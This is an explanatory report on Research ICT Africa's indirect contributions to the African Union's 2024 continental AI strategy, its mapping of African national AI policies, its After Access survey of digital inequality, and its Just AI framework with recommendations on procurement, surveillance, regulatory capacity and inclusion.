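# Research ICT Africa's work on the African Union's AI strategy and national AI policies

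## What Research ICT Africa contributed to the African Union's AI strategy

Research ICT Africa (RIA) is a non-profit think tank and research network in Cape Town that studies how African countries use and govern digital technology. Pria Chetty is its executive director and Araba Sey its deputy director, according to GenTech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa*. Germany's development agency GIZ funded RIA's advice on African data policy, and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported its research programme on responsible AI.

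The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. It covers what governments, AU bodies, companies and donors should do about AI up to 2030. Research ICT Africa (RIA) has an indirect connection to the strategy. It helped a task team write the AU's earlier guidance on data, which the strategy draws on, and hosted a research programme whose leader later became one of the strategy's main drafters. Neither the draft nor the final text shows that RIA drafted the strategy itself.

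### How the African Union makes a strategy

The African Union Commission (AUC), the AU's executive secretariat, prepares a continental policy, often with outside experts and donor money. A Specialised Technical Committee, made up of the ministers responsible for the subject, then reviews it. Finally, the Executive Council, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, formally endorses it.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is not legally binding, because no national parliament votes on it. A treaty binds the states that sign and ratify it, but ratification can take years. The AU's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, was adopted in 2014 and entered into force only in June 2023. The strategy gives member states "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into their own policies, laws and institutions.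 The AU Commission can train officials, hold meetings and look for money, but it cannot penalize a government that does nothing. In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner in charge, urges countries to implement the strategy.

Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, read 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and argued that the AU uses AI policy to mobilise institutions and assert an African approach before the material conditions for one exist. The strategy's figures fit that reading. Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, and existing facilities met about a tenth of the continent's demand. Funding was also missing. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), circulated in May, put the cost of the regional programmes at "ZZZ million", a placeholder, and the drafters had deleted the sentence by July.

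### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The process began in 2019, when the ministers' committee on communication and ICT met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and called for a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African position, a framework for building skills across the continent, and a think tank that would assess projects. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021.

The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, was also working on AI, in parallel with the Commission. In 2021 it and its panel of experts on emerging technologies, known as APET, published a report on AI for Africa's social and economic development. The panel then wrote a plan for regulating and adopting AI, the *Roadmap*, whose introduction also presents it as a "Continental Strategy". An organisation could therefore truthfully say that it had advised on a continental AI strategy for the AU and mean either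 document. The Executive Council endorsed the Commission's strategy in 2024.

The Commission drafted the strategy quickly once it had a mandate. In November 2023 the ministers' committee, meeting in Addis Ababa, approved a conceptual framework setting out the key elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its next session and told the Commission to speed up its work. In April 2024 the Commission held online consultations on four topics: maximising the benefits of AI, addressing its risks and governing it ethically, building capabilities, and cooperation within Africa and beyond. The draft followed in May. Digital Policy Alert's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* dates the AU's adoption of the strategy to 17 June, which is probably when the ministers approved it. The Executive Council approved it at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July.

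The AU went from open consultation to adopting the strategy in about three months. Four of the strategy's five focus areas are nearly identical to the four consultation topics. Matching headings are weak evidence, but they suggest that the structure was largely settled before outsiders commented, and that outsiders could mostly influence what went under each heading.

### What governments and the African Union are supposed to do

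The executive summary has five focus areas and fifteen action areas. A later chapter has six because governance gets its own heading there. The action areas fall under the five focus areas roughly as follows.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Harnessing the benefits of AI | Use in the public sector; use in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education; use by private companies; support for start-ups |
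| Addressing the risks | Governance and regulation; ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
| Building capabilities | Datasets and computing; skills and talent; research and innovation; information integrity and media literacy |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; a larger African part in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |
| Investment | Public and private funding for AI |

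Implementation of the strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, lays the groundwork with governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising and staff training. Six countries had a stand-alone national AI strategy by July 2024. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. The Commission also has to write a separate five-year implementation plan that accounts for member states' differences in electricity, broadband, skills and data law.

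The plan requires a lot of institution-building. At continental level it includes an advisory board to research governance and assist member states, an expert group on peace and security, and an independent ethics board. The ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build novel, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. At national level, each government should have a council of all interested parties to lay the foundations of its AI strategy, and independent institutions that can oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and offer redress to people it harms. Other proposals are more concrete and could start small. One is a public register of the AI systems in use in a country, showing who may be affected, what has gone wrong and how to complain. Another is standards for government purchases of AI.

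All of this needs institutional capacity, meaning staff, budget, skills and a clear mandate. The drafters acknowledged that internal capacity has to grow at all levels, "especially at the AU", which the plan relies on to help 55 governments build theirs. To track progress, they proposed an African AI readiness index that would measure how well equipped each country is to use and govern the technology.

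On inclusion, the principles rule out discrimination by AI on many grounds, including sex, ethnic origin, disability, language and economic status. The actions are to support AI in African languages, prioritize research that helps people with disabilities, provide incentives for innovation led by women, and promote applications suited to rural areas. Governments should also assess the effects of an AI system on people before and after its release.

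In May the African Union's drafters wanted those assessments to protect "marginalised, vulnerable or underserved populations". By July the aim had become respect for diversity and gender equality, and the sentence now ends with a reference to "these groups" although it no longer mentions any. The final text also omits ethnic minorities from the summary's list of people whom AI might discriminate against, and drops a recommendation to regulate AI-based surveillance, particularly surveillance that compromises the work of groups defending other people's rights. It keeps the general warnings about illegal surveillance and the ban on ethnic discrimination, but its requirements for governments are weaker, especially on politically awkward points.

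### The data framework

RIA's clearest commission from the AU concerned data and came three years before the AI strategy. According to RIA's project page, *African Union Data Policy Framework*, the AUC commissioned RIA in 2021 to help develop a data policy for the continent. GIZ funded the work under the DataCipation programme. The AUC convened a task team to draft the text, and RIA gave the team technical assistance. The AU adopted the framework in February 2022.

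The framework is guidance for member states and the regional economic communities, blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa through which the AU does much of its work. It covers the infrastructure a country needs before it can get value from data, and the conditions people need to trust a digital economy. RIA describes it as rights-based, principled and adaptable. After the framework was adopted, RIA also helped the AUC with an implementation plan, which would include a tool for assessing capacity and a checklist for monitoring and evaluation. RIA expected the AU to consider the plan before the end of 2022.

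Why does this matter for AI? Models learn from data, and the AI strategy's drafters saw two problems with African data: most of what public bodies and companies hold is inaccessible, and a handful of firms have most of the data on the African population. They did not write a new set of data rules to deal with this. They sent governments to the framework that already existed, and they did so at several points:

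- National data policies, which should open up non-personal data for AI, belong within the context of the framework.
- Systems for governing and sharing data, along with the law on personal data, should follow its recommendations.
- A future regional instrument on moving data across borders for AI should be in line with both the framework and the Malabo Convention.

A government that follows the AI strategy's advice on data is therefore using a document that RIA helped prepare. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Akana and King'ori also expected data protection and data governance laws to play a key role in how African states regulate AI.

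The credit RIA can claim for this is limited. The account of the commission is RIA's own. RIA advised, a task team drafted and the AU issued the result under its name, so an outsider cannot trace a particular clause to RIA. The framework also connects to the AI strategy mainly through one of the strategy's fifteen action areas, the one on datasets and computing, and to a lesser extent through regional cooperation. Much of the rest of the strategy depends on that one area, which is the best argument for counting the data framework as a substantial contribution to AI policy. But the contribution is to the strategy's foundations, since RIA advised on the framework before anyone had drafted the strategy.

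### Looking for RIA in the text

RIA's name appears once in the May draft and once in the final strategy, both times in the list of abbreviations. Neither version uses the abbreviation in its body text, and neither cites RIA's research, names RIA as a partner or credits it as an author.

RIA's entry in the list of abbreviations looks like a leftover, because the chapters that follow don't discuss RIA. Nor do they discuss some other organisations on the list, such as the World Economic Forum and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. Most likely, an earlier version, or a background paper that the drafters borrowed from, did discuss these organisations. If so, somebody thought RIA worth mentioning at some stage, but the entry is evidence of little more than that.

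RIA has no trace in the strategy comparable to that of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The African Union thanks UNESCO for technical support, and the May draft also credits it with financial support. UNESCO's work appears throughout the strategy, including its recommendation on AI ethics, its method for assessing a country's readiness, its survey of needs in 32 African countries and its ethical impact assessment. Much of the part on media literacy summarises a UNESCO policy brief.

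The acknowledgements also name dozens of people, nearly all with their institution in brackets. The last three, Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, are listed without an affiliation. Rachel Adams has a connection to RIA.

### Rachel Adams and the African Observatory

Adams joined RIA in 2021 as principal researcher, according to her profile at The Conversation. She led two projects there, according to her profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One was the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which does research, trains policymakers and brings together people who work on AI governance. The other became the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures countries' progress in making their use of AI respect human rights. IDRC supported both. *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, a page from the Observatory's funding programme, AI4D, lists RIA as the responsible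 organisation and Adams as principal investigator.

Adams then left RIA to found the Global Center on AI Governance, also in Cape Town, and took both projects with her. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024) announced the move on 16 May 2024, the same month as the draft strategy. After the AU adopted the strategy, the new organisation claimed a "pivotal role" in shaping it. Its *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024) describes Adams and a researcher, Ayantola Alayande, as "deeply involved" in the drafting and consultations, and does not mention RIA. AI4D's profile page, *Rachel Adams*, calls her a lead drafter.

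Whether any of this counts as RIA's contribution depends partly on dates. Research ICT Africa was still publishing news about the Observatory and the Index on its website in the autumn of 2023. By March 2024 the new Center was working under its own name. That month it hosted an African meeting on the UN advisory body's interim report on AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG experts engaged in key AI policy processes* (2024). The Commission held its consultations in April and issued its draft in May, so Adams probably did most of her drafting for the AU as head of the Center. Some of it may have begun earlier, since the conceptual framework dates from November 2023, though the changeover must have been close by then.

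RIA has a stronger claim to have influenced the strategy through the Observatory than through the drafting. The strategy's drafters described the Observatory as one of the initiatives already under way on the continent, and they named it among the organisations they wanted the AU to use to help carry out the strategy. It had earned that standing in about three years of work, most of them at RIA. But it lost some influence between May and July. In May the drafters proposed that the AU set up its own regional AI observatory and monitor progress with the Global Index, which had data on more than 40 African countries. By July an advisory board had replaced the proposed observatory, and the text no longer mentioned the Index. It kept a general promise to work with regional observatories on gathering data.

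I would credit RIA, with IDRC's funding, for providing the setting in which Adams and the Observatory built their expertise and contacts. I would credit the drafting to Adams and her colleagues at the Center, along with the many officials whom the AU names. RIA's training was still useful for policy, even though the people it trained did their drafting after leaving for the Center.

RIA continued its own advocacy on AI governance, and its best-documented submissions went to the United Nations. Its *UN establishes AI governance institutions* (2025) lists contributions to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In these, RIA argued for economic redress as part of AI ethics and for more attention to the perspectives of poorer countries. The second argument is close to the AU's fourteenth action area, on African participation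 in global governance. The two Cape Town organisations continued to cooperate after the split. Scott Timcke of RIA co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) with Adams, Alayande and others.

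## Mapping AI policies and surveying digital inequality

The African Union leaves its member states to write their own AI policies. RIA tracks these policies on an interactive map and runs After Access, a household survey of who has and uses digital technology. A country can be further along in AI policy than in internet access, or the reverse. Ethiopia adopted a national AI strategy in 2024, though most of its adults were offline when RIA surveyed them. South Africa has withdrawn its draft AI policy, but 70% of its adults were online when surveyed.

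### The policy map

Readers can click a country on Research ICT Africa's *National AI strategies and policies in Africa map* to see a description of that country's policy context, the processes under way and any notable developments in AI governance. RIA built it so that researchers, policymakers and advocates could spot gaps, follow progress and help countries learn from one another.

Written descriptions can cover a consultation or an unfinished draft, which a yes or no would miss, but they are harder to check. RIA's introduction to the map gives no date for the last update and no rule for separating drafts from adopted texts. Governments revise drafts, drop them or adopt them under another title, so anyone citing a country's status from the map would do well to check the government's own document too.

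In October and November 2025, Research ICT Africa (RIA) published separate analyses of the Kenyan, Egyptian, Mauritian and Zambian AI strategies, judging each by RIA's own ideas of just AI. The *Africa Policy Tool*, from the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a programme RIA used to host, is broader but less detailed. It lists events as well as policies, including a consultative forum in Uganda and machine-learning meetings in Rwanda and Cameroon, so a country can appear in it without having an AI policy.

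### How many countries have a strategy?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps a stricter list. Its *AI governance in Africa* names 17 African countries with national AI strategies as of April 2026. Mauritius was first, in 2018.

The count of 17 adopters is less certain than it looks. Zimbabwe appears twice, for 2023 and 2026, and the total is 17 only if it is counted once. Lesotho appears both as an adopter and as a country whose strategy is still under development. The link for Mauritania's strategy leads to a file with "Draft" in its name. Without Lesotho and Mauritania, the count falls to 15.

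Other counts differ because they cover different documents, places and years:

- The Center for News, Technology & Innovation, in CNTI's *Sub-Saharan Africa*, found 14 countries in that region that adopted AI strategies or policies between January 2022 and June 2025. The OECD's list has at most 12 for the same region and period, so CNTI probably included policies that the OECD left out.
- The Gambian newspaper The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape* counted twelve national strategies and three national policies. A strategy usually sets out how a country will gain from AI, and a policy lays down more specific principles, but the article concedes that the two often look alike.
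- Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) approached the question from the other end and found about 34 countries that had released no AI policy or roadmap at all.

A government can get onto any of these lists by publishing a document, even if it lacks the money, staff or legal powers to carry it out. The evidence on whether governments can carry out their policies is discouraging. CNTI found no AI legislation adopted by any country in its region during those three and a half years. According to Tech Labari, few policies have clear legal backing, and some governments don't make their strategies public. The OECD reported that clear mandates, coordination between ministries and monitoring were still emerging in most countries.

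A count of policies also doesn't show what they contain. In September 2026, Rebecca Ryakitimbo cited the OECD's figure in *Is gender surviving Africa's AI policy boom?*, written for the Association for Progressive Communications, and asked whether decades of African gender policy were shaping decisions about data, procurement and investment. A strategy can mention women often without changing any of those decisions.

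### Namibia: one country, several answers

Namibia had no AI strategy in April 2025. By then, however, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi had published *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*, a post whose full title referred to Namibia's "Recently Launched AI Strategy". Anyone using it to compile a list of strategies would have wrongly included Namibia. CIPIT later revised the post. The new version, *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes a readiness report written in preparation for a future strategy.

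The readiness report comes from UNESCO, which uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology to assess one country at a time. It looks for gaps in five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Each assessment describes where the country stands and recommends what it should do next.

According to CIPIT, the assessment of Namibia found unclear mandates and overlapping responsibilities. The ICT ministry, the education ministry, the national research commission and the prime minister's office all have a role in digital policy. A 2023 data protection bill had still not become law, although AI systems in health care and public services would process personal data on a large scale. These details are far more useful to a Namibian official than a colour-coded map, but the assessment cannot show whether the government later acted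 on them.

Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), officials of the research commission, gave the most direct answer about the strategy. They wrote in *Namibia* that the commission was still developing it and that the readiness assessment was complete. Namibia therefore belongs in a count of completed assessments or of strategies in preparation, but not in a count of adopted strategies.

Whether a country counts as developing a strategy depends on the source. The OECD's list of countries with a strategy under development omits Namibia but includes Togo and Uganda, based on information from a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi that brought together officials from 12 countries. A country's inclusion may therefore depend partly on whether its officials attended. RIA's map suits a case like Namibia better because it describes ongoing processes. Namibia had been preparing for years. A government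 task force reported on emerging technologies in 2022, and southern African ministers issued a joint statement on AI from Windhoek soon afterwards.

### How After Access works

RIA ran its first surveys of this kind in 17 countries between 2005 and 2008. It named them After Access in the 2017–2018 round to signal an interest in what people do once they are online. The latest round took place in 2022 and 2023 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda, with a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to RIA's *After Access 2022 survey*. Publication has been slow, and RIA's *After Access* page dates the Tanzanian, Kenyan, Ugandan and Ghanaian reports to between July and October 2025.

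The Kenya report, *After Access 2022-2023, Digital Africa Post the Pandemic* (Ndung'u, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), describes the survey method in most detail. RIA starts with the national census, which divides a country into areas of roughly 200 households. It separates urban from rural areas and randomly selects some of each, giving larger areas a higher chance. Software then identifies roofs in satellite images to produce a current list of dwellings, and RIA draws households from that list, usually no more than 20 per area. Interviewers question one randomly chosen person aged 16 or over in each household. RIA then weights the answers to represent the national population.

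The seven samples total 11,875 households, from 1,031 in Uganda to 2,230 in Nigeria. RIA also interviewed 3,904 microenterprises (businesses with up to ten employees). No official list of such businesses exists, so RIA could not weight their answers, and the microenterprise results describe the firms interviewed more accurately than microenterprises as a whole.

RIA aimed for a margin of error of five percentage points, which requires at least 385 people in any group it reports on, assuming a simple random sample. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so a sample drawn neighbourhood by neighbourhood is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, and figures for small groups need particular caution.

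The questions cover devices, skills, barriers, identity documents, mobile money and what people use the internet for. The 2022 round added questions about platform work and about how far people could move work, school and shopping online during the pandemic lockdowns.

### Who was online in 2022

Internet access grew quickly between the last two rounds. Ndung'u and colleagues report that it doubled in Kenya, from 25% of adults in 2018 to 50% in 2022, and rose from 26% to 57% in Ghana. In Uganda it rose from 8% to 22%. The Uganda edition of Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic* (2025) reports that 68% of adults there owned a mobile phone, but only 16% owned a smartphone and 2% a computer.

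RIA measures inequality with a "gap", which is the difference between two groups divided by the average for the whole population. In Kenya, 69% of urban adults and 40% of rural adults were online, a difference of 29 points. Dividing this by the national average of 50% gives a gap of 58%. One advantage of the formula is that swapping the two groups changes only the sign. It also makes the same difference in points produce a larger gap where fewer people are online.

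The table combines these access figures with the gaps reported in *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), RIA's slides for the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG). It also uses the South African access figure from RIA's *Digital Africa post the Pandemic* (2024) and the OECD's list of strategies.

| Country | Adults online, 2022 | Gender gap | Urban–rural gap | National AI strategy, April 2026 |
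|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 70% | 2% | 23% | Under development |
| Ghana | 57% | 27% | 42% | Adopted 2023 |
| Kenya | 50% | 23% | 58% | Adopted 2025 |
| Nigeria | Under half | 54% | 75% | Adopted 2025 |
| Ethiopia | Under half | 52% | 167% | Adopted 2024 |
| Uganda | 22% | 57% | 110% | Under development |

Comparisons over time are less reliable than the 2022 figures. In 2018 RIA counted people who said they currently used the internet, but in 2022 it counted those who had used it in the previous three months. The slides show gaps of 0% for Ethiopia in 2018, but RIA did not survey Ethiopia in that round, so the zeros must mean missing data. The reported rise in Kenya's urban–rural gap, from 0% in 2012 to 146% in 2018, is hard to believe.

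In Kenya, 10% of adults with no education were online, compared with 91% of those with a degree or diploma. Ndung'u and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effects of education and other factors, holding the others constant in each case. Each step up a seven-point scale of education was associated with a chance of being online that was 9.6 percentage points higher. The chance was 11.1 percentage points lower for people who couldn't speak English and 6.2 points lower for those living in rural areas.

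Income mattered too, but less than the report states. The text gives a rise of 2.8 percentage points for every 1% of extra income, but the model uses the logarithm of income, so its coefficient implies a rise of only about two points when income doubles.

Gender was no longer statistically significant after controlling for income, education and the other variables. The report concludes that Kenyan women are behind mainly because they have less money and schooling. This is plausible, but the model still estimated that women were 3.8 points behind comparable men, and the data are compatible with anything from nine points behind to slightly ahead.

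RIA's researchers drew on more than 1,000 in-depth interviews in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, which point to obstacles that a model like this would miss. *Beyond the Access Gap*, a workshop description published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions husbands who control their wives' phones and women who ration data. Research ICT Africa's *Bridging the gender digital divide* found women in Ghana who used their devices capably for work and health information but relied on male relatives for technical help.

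Internet users also differ in what they do online. Across the surveyed countries, 97% of them were on social networks, but far fewer did online work (19% of men and 15% of women) or used government services online (29% and 22%), according to RIA's AfriSIG slides.

### Why global rankings miss this

An international index of AI readiness can only use data that exist for all the countries it compares, and those data are often limited for African countries. Ndung'u and colleagues cite a UN finding that, for eight of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, fewer than half of the world's countries have comparable recent data. The AU's planned readiness index would face the same shortage.

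Available data can mislead as well. Ookla ranks countries by internet speed using tests that people run on their own connections. Of the 40,555 mobile tests in Kenya in 2023, 15,473 came from Nairobi county and about 34 from Tana River. An index that used Kenya's speed score would mostly measure places where people already have good enough internet to test it.

International price comparisons have a similar problem. Mobile data in Kenya is relatively cheap by international standards, but 57% of the country's internet users said in 2022 that the cost of data limited their use, up from 45% in 2018. Whether people can afford data depends on their income as well as the price, and a household survey records both.

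### From internet access to benefit from AI

RIA argues more broadly that each more advanced technology amplifies existing inequality, because people with money and skills can put it to productive use while others are barely online. It calls this the digital inequality paradox. Its surveys are good evidence for the first part of the argument, that the inequality already exists. In Nigeria, which has adopted an AI strategy, RIA found that more than two-thirds of adults owned no smartphone. A plan for AI tutors or chatbots would not reach most of them unless it also dealt with devices, data costs and skills.

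Ndung'u and colleagues point out that governments increasingly make policy from digital data, and that people who are offline barely appear in it. AI systems built on the same data would have the same gap.

The table shows that having an AI strategy is a poor guide to a country's starting point. South Africa has by far the best access and no adopted strategy. The table is not evidence that AI strategies fail, because Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia adopted theirs after the fieldwork. The figures are also four years old, and are probably well out of date for a country where access doubled in the previous four years.

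Internet access is also an imperfect measure of who benefits from AI. The OECD's study describes farming advice that reaches people through extension workers and cooperatives, and diagnostic tools for community health workers. A farmer without a phone could benefit from either. RIA's list of online activities didn't include using AI, so After Access can't show how many people were already using it.

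Harm is even harder to see in these data. RIA asked about harms people experience online, but a woman who has never used the internet can still be refused a loan or lose a welfare payment because of an automated decision, and she may never learn that software was involved. Finding such cases would require records of where governments and companies use AI and how it affects people, such as the public register that the AU's strategy proposes.

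## The Just AI framework and its recommendations on institutions and inclusion

In its Africa Just AI project, RIA uses papers, conferences and policy briefs to address questions such as whether a lender's scoring software or a government tender treats a Kenyan farmer justly. RIA's surveys can show that she is offline, but they can't answer these questions.

The project began as the Just AI Center, with Rachel Adams as principal investigator. According to AI4D's *Just AI Center*, it was meant to give policymakers timely research on sustainable economies, threats from AI and data governance. IDRC and Sweden's development agency, Sida, supported it. Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference* also lists Britain's foreign office among the funders of the wider programme. The project's second phase produced a position paper, the Just AI Framework of Inquiry. Research ICT Africa announced its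 launch in October 2025 in *Grounding AI governance in justice*.

### What the framework asks

Chetty and Sey's *Just AI Framework of Inquiry* sets out nine lines of questioning for people who make, regulate or study AI systems. The topics include structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. Users are supposed to apply the questions along the whole AI value chain, from the electricity, data and labour that go into a model to the people it affects.

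RIA wrote the framework because it finds the usual approaches, built on ethics, fairness and responsibility, inadequate for Africa. As GenTech News reported, RIA objects that they rely largely on companies regulating themselves, and that people in rich countries designed them for rich countries. Chetty's idea of justice is more demanding. It includes redress for historical harms and takes into account who gains when data and value leave a country, so an AI system can be unjust even when it works exactly as intended.

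Kola Ijasan, RIA's research director, turned the idea into plain questions in Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026). Chetty described problems along the value chain in Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026), and Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026) reports further cases from the project's conference. Put together, they look roughly like this:

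| Stage | Question | Problem RIA's researchers and speakers raise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Who owns the infrastructure? | Dependence on a few large cloud companies |
| Data | Who controls it? | People supply language data for very little pay and never own the resulting models |
| Design | Who develops the system, and should it exist in this form? | Credit scores built on records of past exclusion |
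| Purchase | Who captures the value? | Contracts that small African firms cannot win |
| Use | Who is left out, and who answers for harm? | A wrong diagnosis that comes to light twenty years later |

The credit example shows how RIA's approach differs from a list of ethical principles. An auditor with such a list might check that the software treats similar applicants alike and can explain a refusal. The software could pass both checks and still turn down most rural women, because it learned from the old records of lenders who rarely lent to them. RIA's questions would lead the auditor to ask whether loan history is an acceptable test at all.

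RIA overstates the contrast a little, since many fairness audits compare results for men and women and would catch this gap. But an audit of a finished system rarely covers who owns it, who profits, or whether anyone should have built it, and Ijasan thinks those questions come first.

### Procurement and surveillance

Research ICT Africa published two briefs on 3 August 2026 that apply the framework, both by project fellow Hlengiwe Dube. In *Procurement as a justice failure*, Dube (2026) argues that governments and large companies shut small African firms out of AI markets through the ordinary terms of their tenders. Buyers favour size and a track record, demand extensive compliance paperwork and write contracts to avoid risk. Most small firms can't meet those terms. Some AI buyers also bundle several services into one contract or use opaque algorithms to choose the winner.

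A Ugandan ministry that wants a health chatbot in Luganda might issue a single tender for the hosting, the language model, the app and five years of support, open only to companies that have done the same for another government. A ten-person firm in Kampala might build the best Luganda model, but it could not bid. A multinational would win, and the next tender would require experience that only the multinational then had.

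Dube addresses recommendations to regulators, AU bodies and development partners, among others. They have four aims, which an official could apply to the imagined tender as follows:

- To spread the benefits, split the contract so that the Kampala firm can bid for the language model alone.
- To share the risk, make each supplier liable for its own part of the system.
- To recognise local knowledge, score bidders on how well their model handles Luganda.
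- To limit the concentration of control, keep the ministry's rights to its data and its freedom to change supplier.

Dube's evidence concerns procurement rules and contracting practices, which are the right places to look for how exclusion happens. Measuring how much business small firms lose would require records of who bids for AI contracts and who wins them. Buyers also have good reasons for some of the contract terms. If a small supplier goes bankrupt halfway through a contract, patients suffer, and a framework about justice has to account for that harm too.

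The other brief, Dube's *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa* (2026), covers facial recognition, predictive policing, number-plate readers and similar tools. Dube points out that judges who authorise surveillance now have to assess the software that selects the targets, as well as the grounds for suspicion. No independent body is clearly responsible for hearing complaints. Dube also finds problems with oversight by courts, parliaments, data protection authorities, civil society and regional bodies, and with technical audits and redress. The brief proposes reforms based on the framework and African human rights law.

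At least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems that use AI, according to CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Dube adds that many researchers see no significant fall in crime from expanded digital surveillance. RIA is working on AI surveillance, which the AU's strategy largely does not address.

### Eighteen papers on just AI

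RIA held its second Just AI Conference in Johannesburg on 30 and 31 March 2026, with a day for scholars and a day for policymakers. It published the proceedings, *AI governance grounded in justice*, in July. The eighteen papers apply the framework to subjects such as biometric identification, health data, policing, labour and Zimbabwe's digital public infrastructure.

In Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), Sandra Makumbirofa, a senior researcher at the organisation, picked out the methods she found most promising. In one paper, researchers worked with teachers, students, farmers and entrepreneurs to learn how local knowledge and relationships affect whether people take up a technology. In another, residents checked AI-generated maps and corrected their biases. A third examined how community savings associations, whose members pool their money, handle trust,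 accountability and shared decisions, and drew lessons for governing AI.

The mapping method has an obvious advantage because residents can say whether a road exists. The savings associations are a less certain guide, because much of their discipline probably comes from members knowing one another, and the people affected by a national welfare algorithm do not know the officials who run it.

Several papers on national AI policy argue that efficiency is too narrow a test and that governments have to build in public participation, explainability and democratic oversight. Makumbirofa is wary of participation for show. She argues that organisers often measure inclusion by who attended, when they should look at who set the agenda. She recommends involving people from the first choice of topics to the final evaluation, and documenting how their contributions changed decisions. The AU's consultation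 on its AI strategy would probably do badly by that standard, since the AU had apparently settled the main topics beforehand.

### Recommendations on institutional capacity

RIA's most useful point about institutions is that a data protection authority's mandate is too narrow for regulating AI. Many African governments have no AI regulator and let the data protection authority act as one. As Makumbirofa reported from the conference, such an authority deals mainly with personal data, which leaves gaps on competition, workers, consumer protection and the behaviour of the models themselves. The extra work also overloads an office that is already short of resources. The remedy is to state clearly which body is responsible for what.

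Research ICT Africa's *Moving beyond principle* (2026) describes examples that regulators gave at the conference. After a scandal over the chatbot Grok, South Africa's information regulator had to work with data protection and cybersecurity laws at the same time. Zambia's deputy data protection commissioner, Chipego Hakalima, asked how her commission would operate once the national AI policy expired in 2026, with no legislation behind it and the cabinet about to dissolve for elections.

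*The foundations of justice-centred AI governance*, by Achancho, Brown and colleagues, therefore makes coordination one of its five priorities for the states of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). The same four fellows asked for binding rules in Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026). They want the law to require AI systems to be traceable, so that a user or developer can find what caused a harm and who is liable.

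Regulators would need the skills to use such records. *Leveraging economic policy for equitable and just AI in Africa* (Makumbirofa, 2025) recommends audits of algorithms, centres that study how models reach their results, and shared regional AI standards. Sharing makes sense for small states, which would struggle to staff all of this alone.

Chetty's *Rewriting the rules* goes furthest. When AI performs a public function such as allocating welfare, she wants the law to treat the result as "administrative action", so that the existing standards of legality, reasonableness and fair procedure apply. This is probably her most practical proposal, because it uses law and courts that many countries already have. It would work less well for credit, which she also mentions, because a private bank's refusal of a loan is not usually administrative action.

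She also proposes citizen-led oversight councils with statutory power to suspend harmful systems and order changes to their design. The councils would give affected people real authority, but they would also add more bodies to a field where RIA already complains of overlapping responsibilities, and they would compete with regulators for the same few technical experts.

All of these recommendations cost money. Sally Ncube, responding to the conference's keynote, warned that optimistic strategies are repeatedly made "subject to availability of funding". She was speaking after a presentation on Zimbabwe's AI strategy, but the condition would apply to most of the continent's plans. Makumbirofa's brief recommends taxing digital platforms, which could supply some of the money. Reforming procurement costs less than most of the other recommendations, because a government can change its tender rules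 for purchases it already plans to make.

### Recommendations on inclusion

RIA's proposals on gender begin with a call for African research in an earlier brief, *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*, which found that most research on gender and AI was Western. RIA has since published briefs based on After Access about women and digital technology in Nigeria, Uganda and Ghana. Chetty's essay offers more a general direction than a plan, asking for policies that support women in AI from early schooling through technical leadership to senior policymaking.

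The language proposals are more developed. At the conference, Melissa Omino, Leonida Mutuku, Mark Irura and Loise Mboo presented a design for a Kenyan language corpus, a large shared collection of language data. Public money would fund it, and the communities that speak the languages would hold rights in it and share the benefits in tiers. The researchers were still working out how to protect it for decades from changes of government and private capture. Chetty likewise wants communities to own their language data. She objects to "openwashing", in which large companies use open licences to get local work for free.

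Another fellow, Emmanuel Kpakpo Brown, suggested a smaller change that companies could make immediately. They could ask for consent in local languages, with voice prompts, because few people can follow long written terms.

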